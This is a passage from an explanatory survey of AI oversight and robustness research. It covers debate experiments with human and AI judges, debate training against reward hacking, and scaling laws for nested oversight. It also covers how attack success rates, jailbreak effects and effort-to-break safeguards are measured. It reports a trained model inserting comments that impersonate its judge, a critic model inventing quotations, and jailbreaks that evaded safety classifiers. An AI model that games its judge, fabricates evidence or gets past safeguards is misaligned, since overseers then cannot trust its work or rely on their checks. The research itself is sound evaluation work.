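One drawback of the agent score difference is that it uses logarithms, so it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. A judge who gives the true answer 0.02 and the false one 0.01 has a difference of 0.69, more than twice that of the gullible judge, despite giving both answers almost no probability. Averaging can also hide important cases. Suppose honesty scores 0.5 higher than lying on each of 90 questions, and lying scores 1 higher than honesty on each of ten others. The average is still positive, at 0.35, but a system that can recognise the ten questions may learn to lie on them.

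Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 word problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the five agents came from three other models, some with a calculator. Debate gave the largest reward for honesty. A single argument, with no chance for the judge to reply, did no better than the judge alone, and consultancy did worse than both. The researchers suspect that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate. (They calculated these scores from squared errors, because a logarithm runs off to minus infinity when a judge gives an answer no chance at all, so the 0.29 is not on the same scale.)

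This was a small demonstration with one judge. Its main weakness, which many debate experiments share, is that the researchers told a model which answer to defend and assumed that a dishonest system would perform similarly. A model that argues for a wrong sum because the prompt tells it to may be much less convincing than one that training has rewarded for persuasion. If so, the experiment underestimates *f* and overstates the reward for honesty.

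### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the story questions had no strong views about the story, but people who oversee AI systems will often already have views, some of them mistaken. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct those mistaken views.

The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only concerned exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second statement. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief of this kind. Each judge picked a statement,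 read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text to quote from, and then picked again.

Five experiments with a total of 507 people tested debate, consultancy and group discussion. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

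The debate percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before and 53 afterwards, so they come from far fewer than 507 people. This group's low starting score is also a problem. Guessing would give 50%, so if people who had guessed badly simply guessed again, the group's score would rise toward 50% without anyone learning anything, and a before-and-after test would count that as improvement. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. The result is a promising sign that debate helps people, but it doesn't settle whether debate beats consultancy.

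Results for AI judges were mixed. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 91%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

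The researchers also instructed AI judges to start from a false belief. In this condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate gave good enough reasons. A judge that stuck to its error may only have been following instructions.

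Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would reconcile their AI results with those of Khan and colleagues, whose AI judges could not have known the answers in advance.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for a more precise condition. They gave the judge the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and a stronger model's proposed solution. In debate, a critic also examined the solution and could agree with it. The judge then ruled the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the model that had written the solution.

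Plain accuracy would have rewarded blind trust, because one of the stronger models solves 74% of the programming tasks and a judge who approves everything it writes will be about 74% accurate. Elasky and colleagues instead used *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for each class combines the proportion of solutions the judge put in that class that belong there with the proportion of solutions belonging there that the judge found. A judge who approves everything gets 0.85 for the correct class and 0 for the incorrect class, an average of about 0.42.

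Debate raised macro-F1 on three of the five pairs of models tested, by 14.0 points for one pair on programming and by 14.0 and 15.7 points for two pairs on the puzzles. The programming gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. On the other two pairs, both on programming, debate made no measurable difference. Where it helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, which is the more dangerous mistake in training because it teaches a model that bad work is rewarded.

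In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about equally good, so the judge had nothing to gain from it. The judges in those two pairs also largely stopped checking solutions themselves. In the reviewed transcripts where one of them, gpt-oss-20B, reached the right verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after hearing a critic, whose points it summarised instead.

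Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. A single statement from a critic who is free to agree is hardly a debate, so the experiment arguably tests a grading assistant rather than the adversarial theory. The result may still be useful to a developer who wants better grades.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, added mathematics problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. More capable judges may also be the ones that check critics properly, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

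### Training against a judge

None of the 2026 experiments described so far changed the models. A judge may be accurate about the arguments a model produces today and still fail after training has rewarded the model thousands of times for whatever convinces that judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged throughout. *Reward hacking* means that the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

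In the baseline, the model, called Alice, writes a solution, and the judge votes on it eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes that accept the solution, so six votes give 0.75. In debate, the same model also plays Bob, who criticises the solution before the vote and receives the rest of the reward, here 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a separate run that rewarded correct answers directly and served as the upper bound.

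They tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right ones that it rejects. As an example of hacking, suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. The judge accepts 65 of the right solutions and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so the coefficient is 0.63. After more training, Alice still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts all of them and 27 of the wrong ones. Her average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.97, while the coefficient has fallen to 0.27.

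This is roughly what happened in the baseline, except that Alice's accuracy fell after its peak. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% in the run with correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and it comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct answers. The steadiness is more useful, because on a task without an answer key a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

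Slower learning may explain some of that steadiness. To keep the debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of the training examples taught Alice to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly will also learn to cheat more slowly. However, slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak.

Bob needed restrictions too. Without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. When they prompted Bob to confirm correct solutions, the reward overrode the prompt and he learned to quibble anyway. He also invented quotations when he faced a deliberately weakened judge. A rebuttal from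 Alice helped in that case, whereas rebuttals did not help in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which involved no training.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but their result was less reassuring. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this hacking got worse. They also point out that the problems in the Wells study were easier than their own, and that the model had nearly mastered them before training.

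A solver can improve while its judge deteriorates, and the agent score difference helps to explain why. Suppose a critic pressures the judge into rejecting most solutions, so that it accepts only 20% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. If 70 out of 100 solutions are right, the judge's verdict is wrong on 59 of the 100. But a right solution is twice as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so the solver still has an incentive to get the answer right. Judge accuracy and the incentive to be honest can move in opposite directions, so a training experiment needs to report both, along with the quality of the resulting solutions.

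### Oversight success against the Elo gap

Whatever debate does for today's models, the overseer may one day be much less capable than the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to estimate how success changes as that gap widens. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>system</sub> − *E*<sub>overseer</sub>)/400))

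Equal ratings give 50%. If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one time in eleven, or about 9%.

These ratings describe skill at one particular oversight game. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the correct answer. The researchers compared this skill with general ability, using each model's rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. They assume that skill at a game is flat among models too weak to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once models have mastered the game. For debate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges' skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill stayed about the same, which is the pattern one would hope for. But on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, both were mostly flat.

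The researchers extrapolate to *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' chances of success. Two steps at 80% each give a 64% chance overall, which is better than one large step at 50%. They then calculate how many steps would give the best overall chance.

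At a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, in which models hunt for a hidden opponent, look for sabotaged code or try to contain an escaping AI. Debate's rate is higher mostly because a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right one of two answers 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The debate result is therefore less than two points above the rate with no oversight, and the curve settles at about 50% as the gap grows.

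The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, that skill never levels off and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The models were deceptive because the prompt told them to be. The ladder also assumes that a correct verdict in one debate makes the stronger model trustworthy enough to supervise the next model, but a judge can be right about a question without learning how the debater will behave as a judge.

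## Attack success rates

Robustness experiments test how often an attacker gets past a safeguard. They usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved under stated conditions. Two teams can compute this rate for the same model and get very different numbers. Researchers had a more reliable measure when most of them worked on image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as cats and aeroplanes.

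### Robust accuracy on images

In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. To compare defences, they had to agree on how much an attacker may change. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". Each pixel's colour is stored as numbers from 0 to 255, and the most common limit, 8/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8.

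Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define *robust accuracy* as the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change:

robust accuracy = share of pictures *x* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every allowed change *δ*

Here *f* is the classifier and *y* is the correct label. Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers run attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. A better attack might make the classifier get some of those pictures wrong, so the result is an upper bound on the true figure.

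Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks against every entry. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four. Outsiders may submit stronger attacks, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy anyone has found. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier with ordinary training gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones. An entry from 2018 gets 44.04% of the attacked pictures right, and the top entry, from 2024, gets 73.71%, though it trained on 300 million extra synthetic pictures.

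The second entry scored 75.28% against the four standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a further attack brought it down to 73.10%. Four published defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2%.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the measure allows unrealistically strong changes, since even simple programs can detect changes of 8/255, and that results on such small pictures do not carry over to larger ones. Croce and colleagues themselves regard resistance to small changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A classifier with 73% robust accuracy may therefore be unsafe in a car. But because everyone had defined the task in the same way, it is clearly better at that task than a classifier with 44%, and few comparisons between language models are as clear.

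### No limit on the attack, no label for harm

The limit on changes to images made sense because the right answer depends on the picture. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. A model should not give instructions for a nerve agent no matter what the user types, so researchers allow attackers to type anything. But they can't count every input that leads to harmful text as a successful attack, because a user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it has learned nothing new.

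People also disagree about which responses are harmful, and developers disagree about what their models should refuse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tests that treat copying copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so a poor score may reflect a design choice rather than weak resistance to attack. When a test averages copyright with other harms, readers can't tell how much of the score reflects each.

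An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool an image classifier, so if a defence appears to survive unlimited attacks, the evaluation was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check does not work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even against undefended models, and people still find better attacks by hand. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

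Some attacks on agents are easier to score because nobody has to judge how harmful a piece of text is. If an attacker hides an instruction on a web page telling an agent to send an email, researchers can check whether the agent sent it. The limits on what the attacker can do are still vague, however.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field has simply moved from a toy problem to the real one. They agree that the image problem was artificial, and they see value in showing that an attack on a real system works even when nobody can quantify the harm. But they doubt that researchers who could not solve the small, well-defined problem in a decade will make measurable progress on the large, vague one. Like Schwinn and colleagues, they propose defining narrower problems. A team might test one type of harm at a time, on models that other teams can also examine.

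### The parts of the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues break an attack success rate into four parts. The *goals* are the harmful requests that an attacker wants a model to fulfil. The *conditions* include what the attacker knows, which version of the model is under attack and how many attempts are allowed. A *judge*, either a person or a program, decides whether each response is a success. A *combining rule* turns the results of several attempts into one verdict for each goal.

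The estimand is the *attack success probability*. For a single attempt at each request, it is

α = P(*s*(*R*) = 1)

where *R* is the model's response to a request drawn at random from all the requests that the conclusion covers. The function *s* equals 1 if the response truly meets the definition of success and 0 if it does not. Researchers can observe neither all the requests nor *s*. They have a list of requests and a judge, and both may be poor substitutes.

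Suppose researchers try two wordings on ten requests. The first wording succeeds on requests 1 to 4 and the second on requests 4 to 8. The success rate is 45% over all 20 attempts and 50% for the better wording, and 80% of the requests succeed with at least one wording. A paper could report any of these as its attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found two studies that use the name "Top-1" for different measures, one for the share of requests that succeed with at least one wording and the other for the success rate of the best wording. The 50% is also biased slightly upward, because the researchers chose the better wording after seeing the results on these ten requests, and it might do worse on ten new ones.

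Attack success rates can also mislead when some of the test requests aren't harmful. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 "harmful" requests, ten for each of 16 categories from AI companies' usage policies. One request in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Several ask only whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material. A model could reasonably answer many of these requests, but the jailbreak comparison treated a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence of weak safeguards.

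Such lists also do not show that a model is more vulnerable in one category than in another, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests across categories. If the requests about crime are blatant and those about hate speech are subtle, the rates will differ even if the safeguards are equally strong. Comparing categories makes more sense when the requests come from real users, since the rates then describe actual use.

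### One attempt or 392

The combining rule can matter more than the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack method and 0.31 for an older one. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the older method got one. If a single attempt has probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

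1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is about 0.98. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore have a success rate of 98%. The new method may still be better than the old one, but the two figures can't show this because they measure success differently.

The success rate on one attempt does not determine the rate over many attempts, because a model may be more likely to comply with some requests than others. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of harmful requests on the first attempt. The first model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, so its rate after 50 attempts is still 20%. The second has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, so its rate after 50 attempts is almost 100%.

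Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they tested two Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023. They put 100 requests to the models under 49 settings and drew 49 responses to each request under each setting. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all of the settings. The share of requests with at least one success varied much more, because some settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that otherwise had almost none.

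Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the baseline test from the large comparison of jailbreaks. The original researchers sent each of their 160 requests once, unmodified, to the smallest Llama 2 model and reported a success rate of 0.31, but they allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts, under a different setting, the rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the comparison scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

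Many of the 160 requests were not dangerous, so the 83% figure is not the rate at which the model complied with dangerous requests. The two studies also used different judges, which makes the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 uncertain. But the result undermines the claim that most of those jailbreaks were effective, because repeating the unmodified request would have worked better. Studies that allow an attack many attempts should allow the same number for the unmodified request.

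The one-attempt rate is relevant to someone worried that a model will occasionally offend ordinary users. A rate that allows many attempts is relevant when a determined attacker needs only one good answer and can recognise it among the bad ones. But a company may ban an account after a few suspicious requests, in which case the rate for 392 attempts overstates the attacker's chance of success.

### When the judge makes mistakes

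Suppose every team uses the same requests and allows one attempt. The judge can still distort the comparison. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, the judge sees real successes in a share *a* of responses and failures in the remaining 1 − *a*, so on average the reported rate will be

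expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two systems with the same true attack success rate, 0.5. Out of 1,000 responses from each, 500 are real successes. On the first system, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16. It counts 380 of the real successes and 80 of the failures as successes, and reports 0.46. On the second system, the judge's rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so it counts 450 real successes and 150 failures and reports 0.60, which makes the second system appear clearly less safe.

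A team that validated the judge in the usual way would not notice. On the first system the judge is right about 380 successes and 420 failures, and on the second about 450 successes and 350 failures. Its accuracy is 80% both times. To find the problem, researchers have to measure the two error rates separately for each system. They can then recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

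This gives 0.5 for both systems. The correction requires hand-labeling a sample of responses from every system. It also becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

False positives matter most when a model is very robust. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, a model that never complies with a harmful request will have a reported success rate of 5%. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of real successes, the reported rate is about 5.9%. Most of that is false positives, so further improvement in the model would hardly change it.

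Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of judge changed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. A judge that followed fixed rules gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Eight judges and one set of answers

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge. Only 13 used human annotators.

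Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. Using 520 harmful requests from a widely used list, they ran two attacks on each of two Meta models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They gave the resulting 2,080 responses to eight automated judges. One searched for refusal phrases, three were programs trained to spot unsafe text, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses from the weaker attack by hand and found that 48 (4.6%) were real successes.

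| Judge | Real successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Reported rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6 |

The last column, calculated from the counts, shows that an attack success rate can look accurate even when the judge is often wrong about which attacks succeeded. OpenAI Moderation, a tool for flagging unsafe text, is one point away from the human figure, closer than the other three automated judges in the table. But it found only 13 of the 48 real successes, and 45 of the 58 responses it flagged were harmless by the human labels. Its rate was close to the human figure because the 35 successes it missed nearly offset the 45 harmless responses it flagged.

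The mistakes did not cancel out within each model. By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, a statistically significant difference. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scores the response without the request, so it can flag a refusal that names the danger. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% compared with 1.9% for Llama 3, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It missed many successful attacks on Llama 3 that requested fake news and fake reviews.

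Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody that would fool nobody. The definition Wan and colleagues wrote for the human labels depends on the type of request. A response about weapons or hacking counts as harmful if it gives steps, even if they would not work, while fake news has to be believable enough to do harm. Other equally reasonable definitions would change the count.

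The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as a success. One version of GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s, as some published studies do.

These results come from small, old models and one person's labels, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reference point, not the truth. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, most of them obvious failures. The 112 responses on which they split included 39 of the 48 real successes, so agreement was poorest on the responses that determine the rate. All eight judges still rated the second attack at least 58 points above the first on both models. A gap that large is probably reliable whichever judge a study used, but a gap of three or four points between two models needs a second judge and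 some hand-checked answers.

### Whether the answer is any use

Many automated judges count any response other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is confused or made up and would be useless to an attacker. It takes an expert to decide whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even an expert can't tell from the answer alone whether the model could have given a better one.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, was an early attempt to deal with this. According to *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Souly and colleagues tested jailbreaks on models that had no safety training, and found that putting MMLU exam questions through a jailbreak made models worse at answering them. The benchmark still relied on a language model to grade the harmful answers.

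Nikolić and colleagues avoid that problem by using harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They make a model refuse these questions, either by instructing it to or by training it further. In another version, they reword the problems to mention bombs, which triggers the refusals the developer built in. The rewording might itself confuse the model, so they also write a version about unicorns and other harmless things, and keep only the problems the model gets right in that version. They then jailbreak the model and mark its answers.

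The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Suppose a model originally gets 90 out of 100 questions right. After a jailbreak, it answers 80 of them, 36 correctly. Its accuracy on those 80 is 45%, half the original 90%, so the tax is 0.5. The attack has a success rate of 80%, but the attacker gets only 36 correct answers.

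Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found that those with similar success rates could reduce a model's accuracy by very different amounts. On mathematics, the worst jailbreak removed up to 92% of the model's accuracy, while the best had almost no effect on it. Models could still answer accurately under the best jailbreaks, which shows that training them to refuse had not removed their ability to answer.

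For a while this was mildly reassuring, because it suggested that attackers who got past the safeguards would often get poor answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this protection shrinks as models improve. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five of the company's Claude models, using questions in biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would.

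The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Even after a jailbreak, that model on average did better on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Weaker models often failed because they could not make sense of the altered request, which was less of an obstacle for stronger ones. (These losses are not directly comparable with the 92%, which is the worst result for a single attack on a different task. Zhu and colleagues also divide by all the questions, so an unanswered one counts as a loss.)

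The loss was larger on tasks that need more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across the five models on the set that required the most and 12.0% on the set that required the least. In a preliminary test on one agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore still impair models on long projects, though one such test is weak evidence. All the main tests were multiple-choice, so they measure a model's ability to guide a novice through an experiment less directly than laboratory trials do. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a leading model should not assume that jailbreaks make it much less capable. Their results support that, since the loss is smallest for the models that could do the most damage.

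### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Defences with low reported attack success rates have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Schwinn and colleagues describe this pattern in image classifiers, where later evaluations showed that most new defences without a mathematical guarantee were weaker than first reported. The evaluators often needed only standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

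A *static* test puts the same requests and attacks to every model. In an *adaptive* test, attackers study the defence and change their approach until they succeed or run out of time. Static tests are easy to run, repeatable, and good at catching regressions, which are new faults introduced by an update. If a developer runs 1,000 fixed attacks after each update and the number of successes rises from 10 to 40, the update probably weakened something, because chance would very rarely produce such a rise. It hardly matters that the list of attacks is incomplete. The judge's mistakes also matter less if it makes the same ones before and after the update, but it may not do so if the update changes the style of the refusals, for instance by making the model name the danger it is refusing to help with.

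A fall from 40 to 10 is harder to interpret. The model may have become more robust, or it may have learned to resist only those 1,000 attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a test is no longer valid for comparing two versions of a model if its questions are in the newer version's training data, even by accident. Companies also update their systems without announcing it, so a rate that outsiders measure one month may not describe the system the next.

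Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they argue that this is progress on the average case. They say the worst case has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful text under some attack. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 results illustrate the difference. They measured how often jailbreaks evaded the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous biology requests on three of its models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never succeeded, but the strongest, which an automated search had tuned against those same classifiers, evaded them on 92% to 100% of the requests and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5% of its original level.

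If one attack out of 28 evaded a classifier 96% of the time and the rest never did, the average would be 3.4%. That figure would be accurate, but it would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who knew which attack worked. The result for the strongest attack rests on 25 requests, so even 25 evasions out of 25 would be compatible with a true rate of a little under 90%. The exchanges that the classifier let through were also not necessarily harmful, since the model could still have refused or given a poor answer. The percentage also doesn't measure how much work the attack took, which largely determines who could carry it out.

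RobustBench combined both kinds of test by running the same attacks on every entry and lowering an entry's score whenever somebody found a better attack. Language-model developers could do the same by publishing the results of a fixed test next to the highest attack success rate any outside team achieved, and stating the requests, number of attempts and judge for each.

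## The compute, queries and hours needed to break a safeguard

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, try to get past the safeguards of leading AI models. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A *universal jailbreak* is a method that works on most or all forbidden requests in an area such as biological weapons. If skilled testers can eventually break every system, the attack success rate at unlimited effort will be close to 100% for all of them, and it can't separate good safeguards from bad ones. The effort required is a more useful measure, because one of those systems took ten minutes to break and another took more than seven hours.

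*Effort to break* is the compute, queries, money or expert hours that an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard.

### Safes and ciphers

Safe makers have long measured security this way. The American testing company UL gives some safes a TL-30 rating, meaning that the door withstood 30 minutes of work by technicians with hand and power tools. Buyers know that a burglar can eventually open the safe, and they use the rating to judge whether a guard would arrive first.

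Cryptographers use a similar idea called the *work factor*, the amount of computation needed to carry out the best known attack on a cipher. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one will go through about half of them on average before finding the right one. At a trillion keys a second, that would take about five billion billion years.

Nobody can do that calculation for a chatbot, because there is no list of keys to count. Nobody has proved that the common ciphers can't be broken faster than by trying every key, but cryptographers have attacked the same ciphers for decades and found only slightly faster methods. A company, however, may replace a chatbot's safeguards before outsiders have studied them for a year.

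Jailbreaks are also much easier to copy than burglaries. A burglar who spends half an hour on one safe has to spend about as long on the next, but someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and other people can copy it in seconds. The first break may therefore take a lot of effort and later ones almost none, until the developer notices and fixes the fault. Developers can't fix the copies of an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because those copies run on other people's computers.

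### What a success or a failure shows

A successful attack sets an upper bound on the effort needed to break a safeguard, but a failed attack does not set a lower bound. If a tester breaks a safeguard in seven hours, someone with the same skills and access needs at most seven hours, and possibly less, since the tester may have missed a quicker method. If the tester gives up after seven hours, there could still be a method that takes ten minutes.

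| Measure | What stays fixed | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker compute | The attack program, the model and the requests | An upper bound, which a better program could reduce |
| Queries | The system and the attacker's access to it | An upper bound on messages sent, which leaves out planning and practice elsewhere |
| Expert hours | The testers, their tools and the target | An upper bound for people with those skills |
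| Money | The prices of labour and compute | An upper bound at those prices |
| Bounty with no winner | The prize, the deadline and the entrants | No bound in either direction |

Compute is the easiest of the three to measure repeatedly, but each measurement covers only one method of attack. Queries matter because a company can count them. Expert hours include thinking time, which is often most of the work, but they vary greatly between experts. A *bounty programme* pays outsiders who break a safeguard and report how they did it. An unclaimed bounty may mean that nobody found a break, or that somebody found one and thought it was worth more than the bounty.

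### Reading a curve of success against budget

A single success rate at a single budget can hide large differences. Suppose the same automated attack runs against two invented defences, with these invented results:

| Budget per request | Defence A, per cent broken | Defence B, per cent broken |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 8 | 1 |
| $100 | 10 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 12 | 65 |

A study with a budget of $100 per request would report a tie, and one with $10 would find B more robust. An attacker with $1,000 would succeed much more often against B. The 65% figure for B follows from the formula for repeated attempts if every $100 buys an independent 10% chance of success on any request.

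Researchers usually plot such results with the budget on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor. The slope is the number of percentage points an attacker gains per step. A's curve rises by two points with each tenfold increase in budget, while B's rises by nine points with the first increase and 55 with the second. When a curve is steep, the reported rate holds only for attackers whose budgets are as small as the researchers'.

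A flat curve is evidence of robustness only against the attack that produced it. If A's line continued to rise at two points per step, an attacker would have to spend $10²² per request to succeed half the time, and would presumably try a different attack first.

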